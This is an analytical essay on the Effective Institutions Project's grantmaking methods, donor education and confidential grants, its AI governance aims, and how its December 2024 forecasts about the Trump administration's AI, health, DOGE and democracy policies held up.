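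The fund's one firm requirement was that, at some point between the grant and the intended benefit, an important institution had to act differently than it otherwise would have. EIP didn't hold an open call for proposals, because it was still building its systems and didn't want to make commitments it might not keep. Instead, it asked other funders to share proposals, asked its advisers and experts for recommendations, searched databases of past grants, and looked for promising groups while researching particular institutions.

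This search found nearly 200 opportunities, and EIP had completed preliminary evaluations of 45 by the time of the announcement. Each evaluation covered the project's strategy, what an additional grant would achieve, the risks and the main uncertainties, and EIP often interviewed the people involved. The most promising projects then received a formal evaluation, including a rough estimate of costs and benefits. For this stage, EIP used the fuller version of its 2021 framework, which includes the risk of accidental harm. EIP planned to use the estimates mainly to check whether its assumptions made sense together. This is a sensible use of very uncertain numbers, but it leaves much of the final choice to judgement.

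EIP used two tests to decide which projects deserved serious attention. For the first, "big if true", it considered how much the world would gain if the project achieved all its goals. This test alone would reward grand promises, so EIP also asked for a legible theory of change, a clear explanation of how the work would change an institution's behaviour.

EIP illustrated the second test with an industry that has a collective action problem, in which all the companies would benefit from a change but none will make it alone. One proposal is to fund fellowships for postdoctoral researchers, who would publish journal articles about the problem. For this to work, the researchers must find a solution, the companies must notice it, and rivals must then agree to adopt it. The proposal doesn't explain how any of these steps would happen. The other proposal is to bring the companies together at a roundtable,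 use a facilitation method that has worked in high-stakes negotiations, and try to get them to commit to a solution. EIP found the roundtable's theory of change clearer, but added that the merit of either proposal would depend on the details.

A clear plan can still be a poor choice for a donor. The companies may not come, or may sign something too weak to matter, and they may need academic research to give them a workable solution to sign. The test also tends to favour projects aimed at a particular decision, which EIP acknowledged are easier to evaluate, over slow work on an institution's culture, incentives or habits. EIP was open to that slower work and thought its benefits could last longer and spread further than those of a single policy win.

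EIP expected to recommend about equal numbers of projects to the fund from inside effective altruism, near it and outside it, to counter funders' tendency to find projects through networks they already know. Groups outside the movement often have much longer relationships with the institutions concerned. EIP also planned to be slightly cautious in the first round, to check how accurately it judged risk before backing riskier projects. This follows Moss's advice to experiment before committing.

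EIP also considered whether a project would eventually find money elsewhere, which tended to favour newer, smaller and more obscure groups. This fits the aim of counterfactual impact, but it can create bad incentives. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that donors who insist on being the funder of last resort reward charities for putting their best work at risk and punish those that protect it. EIP's rule was milder, since EIP didn't reject a project only because it would find other funding.

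EIP intended to settle its grants by the end of January 2023, but it doesn't appear to have published which projects it chose or how they turned out. The fund's donation page, *EIP Innovation Fund*, describes its purpose in a sentence and names no recipients. On its main donation page, EIP asks for money for its running costs and a newer AI fund, and doesn't list the Innovation Fund. According to Grantable, EIP made two grants totaling $42,000 in 2024, but it is unclear whether they were connected to the fund. EIP's influence may have come mainly through referrals, since it expected its top recommendations to be able to use many times more money than it could give them.

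### Teaching and advising AI donors

By 2024 EIP was devoting most of its resources to AI governance, and educating donors was a large part of that work. EIP described a workshop for AI funders in a message that Founders Pledge published with its endorsement. It had designed and presented the workshop with the forecasting platform Metaculus and the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research group. The aim was "collective sense-making and strategic clarity", which presumably meant comparing views of where AI was heading before deciding what to fund. The participants planned to give hundreds of millions of dollars to AI research and advocacy that year. EIP was also partnering with Forward Global, a network for donors, on a series of six classes about AI.

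Founders Pledge believed that EIP was the only organisation trying both to reach large mainstream donors and to get the separate camps of AI funders talking to each other. This could be valuable if donors worried about present-day harms and donors worried about extinction would otherwise fund competing campaigns. However, the participants planned to spend the hundreds of millions anyway. EIP did not report which grants, if any, they changed because of the workshop, so we can't measure its effect.

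EIP's teaching also has a fundraising purpose. Founders Pledge listed "grow the pie of available funding" among its goals, and EIP recommends particular AI projects to the donors it educates. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with close ties to effective altruism, recommended $400,000 over two years for EIP's fundraising, advising, research and outreach on AI governance, according to its grant notice, *Effective Institutions Project AI governance work*. Donors who take EIP's classes are learning from an organisation that already favours spending more on the subject.

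EIP now also has its own fund for these donors. *The Foundation Layer Fund*, its donation page, names Tyler John of EIP as the manager and lists five areas for grants: research on making AI follow instructions reliably; technology to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and to check compliance with treaties; defences against AI-enabled pandemics; ways to prevent the concentration of power; and the talent and infrastructure for all of these. The Innovation Fund accepted any issue, provided that an institution would change its behaviour. The newer fund starts from one issue and supports technical research as well as institutional reform, so in EIP's terms it is closer to an issue-centred strategy.

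### Confidential grants and public accountability

EIP gave reasons for keeping some of its recommendations secret. Some groups want to explain their aims and methods openly, while others avoid publicity or actively hide their work. EIP held that the decision to reveal a project should depend on what would help it succeed, and that funders should respect a grantee's wishes by default. It said it might publish some of its recommendations where this was safe. Discretion makes sense in this field because an official may speak frankly to a private adviser but refuse to join a public campaign, and publicity could expose a group working under a hostile government.

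Secrecy does more harm here than in most philanthropy, because the grants are meant to change what governments and large companies do. People affected by a project can't object to it if they have never heard of it. Secrecy also prevents donors from comparing EIP's predictions with what happened, and prevents EIP from showing that it has answered the objection that it names targets without knowing how to influence them.

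The best outside evidence comes from Zvi, who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He reviewed private information about EIP's projects and confirmed "some big wins", including a contribution to better safety practices at a major AI laboratory. His account is some evidence of EIP's influence, since he had seen material that other outsiders hadn't. But he didn't name the laboratory, describe the change or explain how he knew EIP had contributed to it, and he warned that he had too little time to investigate the fund's applicants thoroughly. He also hadn't reviewed EIP's advice to donors, and based his confidence in that advice on what he had seen of EIP's other work.

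Other funders have disclosed more. SoGive named its six grantees, with their permission, and published the amounts and its reasons. Founders Pledge describes four small EIP pilot projects on attitudes to AI safety inside big technology companies in *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*. One examined whether to launch a think tank aimed at AI laboratories, and another explored how to help Google understand the safety of artificial general intelligence. If Founders Pledge can name Google as a target, EIP could probably say more about some of its own grants. Even where it can't name anyone, it could report how many of the 45 projects it funded, how many did what they promised, and whether its first-round judgements about risk were accurate.

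## Where does he think AI governance effort should go, and how does democracy bear on it?

The Effective Institutions Project (EIP) wants governments and AI companies to make safer choices while the basic rules for AI are still unsettled. In December 2024, it judged US AI policy to be the best opportunity to influence the incoming Trump administration. It also feared that a reckless AI policy could leave a few officials and executives in control of the country. Events have since gone worse than EIP forecast on global health and democracy, and the record on AI is mixed.

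Moss has published little on AI under his own name, so most of these views are EIP's. Between 2016 and March 2026, he wrote only one EA Forum post with AI in its title under the username IanDavidMoss, a 2022 question about which near-term uses of advanced AI would matter most.

### What EIP wants for AI

EIP expects that within a few years governments and companies will settle many of the laws and norms that will govern AI for decades. According to Founders Pledge, it wants them to prepare both for today's systems and for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the course of civilisation. It also wants them to give society time to agree on how to develop the technology.

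EIP plans, in part, to build coalitions across the rival camps in AI policy. People who worry about discrimination or lost jobs often distrust people who worry about extinction, but both might support independent tests of a model before its release. But a coalition can only push for what its members agree on. For example, one camp might care enormously about limiting how powerful models may become, while the other might see such a limit as a distraction.

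EIP also tries to make particular institutions better at handling AI. It introduces safety researchers to the major laboratories, publishes reports by credible insiders, and commissions studies of how bodies such as the US National Security Council could respond better to AI's risks and opportunities. This kind of work can be fragile. When the Trump administration sharply cut the council's staff in May 2025, any expertise that reformers had helped to build there could have left with the departing staff.

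EIP has written about AI policy for donors since at least September 2023, when it published *A Funder's Guide to AI Governance*. In its AI governance primer, EIP saw many reasons to be excited about AI but argued that society urgently needed more "guardrails, security, and democratic control" before trusting it to serve the common good.

In EIP's best-case scenario for the Trump administration, the government would keep the parts of President Biden's AI executive order that dealt with accidents and misuse, or replace them with something at least as good. Congress would fund the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested advanced models, and the government would audit the leading laboratories' strongest models before release. Officials would avoid a surge in spending on military AI and domestic surveillance, fund useful applications such as medical research, and at least not block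 other countries' efforts at international cooperation.

The Foundation Layer Fund, a newer part of the Effective Institutions Project's work, aims to prevent the concentration of power through audits of models, human oversight of advanced AI, AI tools that help people coordinate, and new economic mechanisms. An audit might catch a company that had secretly trained a model to serve its own executives. It would offer much less protection against a government that controlled both the models and the auditors, so courts and legislatures would still have to limit that government's power.

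### Forecasting the Trump administration

The most detailed public statement on American politics from the Effective Institutions Project (EIP) is a primer that Moss posted on 20 December 2024. It is written in EIP's name and first appeared in its newsletter, The Observatory. *Introducing The Observatory*, the newsletter's opening statement, describes the core of EIP's work as monitoring the most important institutions and interpreting what they do.

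For each of five themes, EIP described plausible best and worst cases for the next four years and predicted the outcome on a scale from 0 to 10. A score of 1 meant the worst case and 9 meant the best, with 0 and 10 reserved for outcomes outside that range. The scores were relative to expectations, so a high score didn't necessarily mean that EIP expected things to improve.

| Theme | Score | Part of the best case | Part of the worst case |
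|---|---|---|---|
| AI and emerging technologies | 6 | Government audits of leading models before release | An arms race with China and no protection against large-scale misuse |
| National security and foreign policy | 6 | An end to the war in Ukraine on tolerable terms; new nuclear arms talks | Russian control of Ukraine; a much higher risk of war with China |
| Global health | 5 | Continued American funding for the World Health Organization (WHO) | Withdrawal from the WHO; a return of measles |
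| State capacity | 5 | Legal, well-chosen cuts to bureaucracy | Badly aimed cuts and a constitutional crisis |
| Democracy and the rule of law | 4 | Obedience to court orders; few political prosecutions | Prosecution of opponents; voting rules that entrench Republican control of Congress |

EIP gave AI a 6 because some of the people proposed for AI posts seemed worried about unrestrained development, and because Congress mostly seemed to be ignoring the subject. On foreign policy, it weighed hawkish appointments against Trump's decision to invite China's leader, Xi Jinping, to the inauguration. It scored democracy "4/10 and dropping", largely because it thought Trump had made some cabinet picks to provoke, and Republican senators were struggling to resist them.

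These scores aren't very informative. They all fall between 4 and 6, although EIP expected the administration to be "high-variance", with wild ideas getting far and decisions suddenly reversed. A score of 5 could mean that EIP was sure of a mediocre outcome, or that it saw an even chance of the best and worst cases (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5). A donor would prepare very differently for the two. Each scenario also combined many events, so observers could disagree about the right score even after seeing what happened. Readers could have checked EIP's accuracy if it had given a separate probability for each event, such as withdrawal from the WHO by a certain date.

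### Where EIP thought influence was possible

EIP then listed five opportunities and its confidence in each:

- AI policy, with moderate-to-high confidence
- relations between the US and China, with moderate confidence
- the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), with weak-to-moderate confidence
- core democratic norms, also with weak-to-moderate confidence
- keeping the US in the WHO, with weak confidence

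EIP made AI its top priority because Trump's AI policy seemed unusually open to outside input and the next few years might decide the course of regulation in America and, through it, the world. It thought the most likely failure was that the administration would move too fast and neglect safety in order to beat China.

EIP wanted China policy to be based on a realistic view of the country's abilities and aims, because a miscalculation could have irreversible consequences. It didn't take a generally hawkish or friendly position. It recommended nuclear hotlines, as well as dialogues between private experts from both countries, sometimes with officials present.

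DOGE was a cost-cutting body that Trump had asked the businessmen Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy to lead. EIP thought it was roughly aimed at a real problem, the slowness and rigidity of large parts of the government. EIP also thought DOGE could either cripple the government's most valuable work or produce some of the administration's biggest achievements, and that outside engagement might determine which happened.

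EIP's confidence levels describe how sure it was that an area offered a good opportunity, not how likely anyone was to succeed. That explains why democracy had the lowest forecast but didn't come first. EIP thought it was too early to know which battles over judicial independence or respect for election results were worth fighting, and noted that a president with the support of Congress and the Supreme Court can do almost anything. A donor who cares about tractability may reasonably pass over a serious problem that nobody has a good plan for.

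### Why democracy matters to EIP

Moss was concerned about American politics before EIP existed. According to InfluenceWatch, he expressed concern about the country's future after Trump's election in 2016. On 14 October 2020, two months before he announced the group that became EIP, he published two Forum posts, one on when effective altruists should support or oppose political candidates and one recommending priorities for that year's American elections. EIP has since run a project called Revitalizing American Governance, which the Packard Foundation supported in 2024 through its funding for democracy and rights.

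EIP's argument for democracy starts from wellbeing. It cited research that people in democracies are more satisfied with their lives, even after researchers control for other differences. Perceived freedom also correlates with life satisfaction, and EIP thought this was connected to civil liberties such as free expression.

Even a small effect of this kind on each person would be large in total. Suppose losing democratic protections lowered the average American's life satisfaction by 0.1 points on a 10-point scale. Over 330 million people, that would be a loss of 33 million WELLBYs a year. EIP's benchmark for malaria work is about $25 per WELLBY, so a $10 million campaign would have to produce 400,000 WELLBYs to do as well. Lowering the chance of one year of this loss by about 1.2 percentage points would be enough.

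The 0.1 is the weak part of that sum, because democracies tend to differ from other countries in many ways and it is hard to control for all of them. *How Government Affects Wellbeing*, a textbook chapter, describes research by Besley and colleagues finding that countries whose governments were strong across several kinds of capacity also had the highest average life satisfaction. Some of the apparent benefit of voting may therefore come from competent administration. People can also feel free in a country with few political rights, or feel trapped by poverty in one with many. The research gives some reason to value democracy, but a donor can't use it to estimate how much wellbeing Americans would lose if a president ignored a court order.

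EIP's worst case for AI gives a stronger reason. In this scenario, the administration spends heavily on artificial general intelligence for military use because it believes it is in a race with China, and the spending starts the race. Fear of losing then encourages companies to cut corners and makes armed conflict more likely. The government also leaves commercial AI almost unregulated, so the leading developers can use their position to extract money from everyone else, and inequality grows.

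As AI spreads through the economy and critical infrastructure, officials, AI executives, investors and defence contractors become an oligarchy powerful enough to threaten independent institutions and the rule of law. Anyone who calls for restraint is branded anti-American, so the political system can no longer correct the mistake. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025) describes a similar danger, in which AI adds to existing concentrations of wealth and power until only the façade of democracy remains.

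If a few people control very capable AI, then courts, elections and a free press may be the only ways to hold them accountable. This argument doesn't depend on a correlation between voting and happiness. It also makes EIP's separate scores for AI and democracy somewhat artificial, because excellent rules for testing models would do little if the administration that adopted them could ignore them whenever they became inconvenient.

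### How the forecasts held up

The opportunity to keep the US in the WHO closed almost at once. Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as EIP had warned he might, and the US left a year later. EIP had based its forecast for global health partly on the lack of public talk about leaving international bodies, although it noted elsewhere in the same primer that some of Trump's allies were discussing this. US measles cases in 2025 were the highest in more than 30 years. One part of the worst case didn't happen, since the WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 without the US. Even so, a score of 5 now looks much too high.

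DOGE also ended up closer to the worst case. Ramaswamy left in January 2025 and Musk in May. That November, Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body. By then it had helped dismantle the US Agency for International Development, which ran much of the foreign health aid that EIP hoped Congress would preserve. EIP had focused mainly on how DOGE would affect state capacity, but some of the worst damage was to global health.

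EIP was right to rate democracy lowest. In September 2025 the Justice Department indicted James Comey, a former FBI director, days after Trump publicly demanded that it prosecute Comey and other opponents. By early 2026, challenges to Trump's emergency tariffs and to his dismissal of officials at independent agencies had reached the Supreme Court, according to *Transforming Public Governance Institutions*. But in November 2025 a judge threw out the Comey case, and Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey. Courts and voters could still resist the president, whereas in EIP's worst case neither Congress nor the courts would stop him.

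AI policy is harder to judge. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so part of EIP's best case came true. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says in its newsletter *What does global governance of AI look like?* that the White House put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026.

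The administration's broader policy put competition first but kept some safety work. In January 2025, Trump signed an order that made American dominance in AI the national policy. The AI Action Plan in July called for fewer regulations but also recommended that the renamed institute test leading models for national security risks. In December, another order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

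EIP was right that the administration's approach would be fluid and that competition with China would shape it. But its worst case assumed the White House would leave commercial AI alone, and by 2026 officials were restricting particular models. These restrictions may reduce some dangers, but they give the executive branch a lot of discretion. An administration that can restrict a model because it is dangerous might also restrict one because its developer has offended the president. Laws with clear criteria and appeals to a court would make that harder, which is another reason to treat AI policy and democracy together.

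### Engage or resist?

EIP advised leaders both to protect checks and balances and to direct the administration's appetite for change towards things that needed changing. It thought trying to guide the administration was a significant opportunity because of the US government's influence, but warned that the benefits might not last.

The case for engaging with the Trump administration is strongest on AI, where some influential people in and around it take the risks seriously. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that superintelligence might come soon. But he thought most proposals for governing it were premature, and preferred layered technical defences and private governance to heavy regulation. An organisation that refused to speak to anyone in Trump's circle would lose the chance to work with people like Ball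 on those defences, though speaking to them would probably still not secure the mandatory audits in EIP's best case.

The case for resisting follows from Lizka V's point that competent advice does harm when an institution's aims are harmful. That point applies most clearly to DOGE. Before EIP recommended guiding DOGE, Moss had commented on the Forum that Musk was exceptionally powerful and seemed to lack the "epistemic guardrails" that leaders in effective altruism try to observe. He expected Musk and the movement to come into conflict. His worry turned out to be a better guide to DOGE than EIP's hope of steering it, and nothing EIP has published shows that outside engagement softened the cuts.

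Engagement can also make resistance harder. An adviser who depends on access to officials has a reason to keep quiet when those officials defy a court, and may make them look more respectable by working with them. Because EIP is a charity, tax law lets it argue for policies but bars it from partisan campaigns, so it has to leave some of the most direct ways of opposing an administration to others.

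*Why isn't anti-fascism a bigger topic at EAG events*, an EA Forum post about the movement's conferences, suggests that readers decide in advance which events would convince them that creeping authoritarianism deserves their time. This resembles the tripwires that Moss recommended to foundations in 2021. EIP said only that it would monitor democratic norms closely. It could have named events, such as open defiance of the Supreme Court, that would make it stop advising the administration and urge donors to move their money to defending courts and elections.

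Donors can take different approaches to different projects. Nuclear hotlines and tests for dangerous AI capabilities are useful under almost any government, so the case for helping officials with them is strong even when those officials have bad aims elsewhere. By contrast, the value of strengthening the president's general power to act depends on what the president wants and whether anyone can stop him. On this reasoning, EIP's plan to strengthen the National Security Council needed more caution than its support for safety testing. Its weak-to-moderate confidence in defending democratic norms also looks too low, since an unrestrained executive could reverse every other gain EIP hoped for in Washington.
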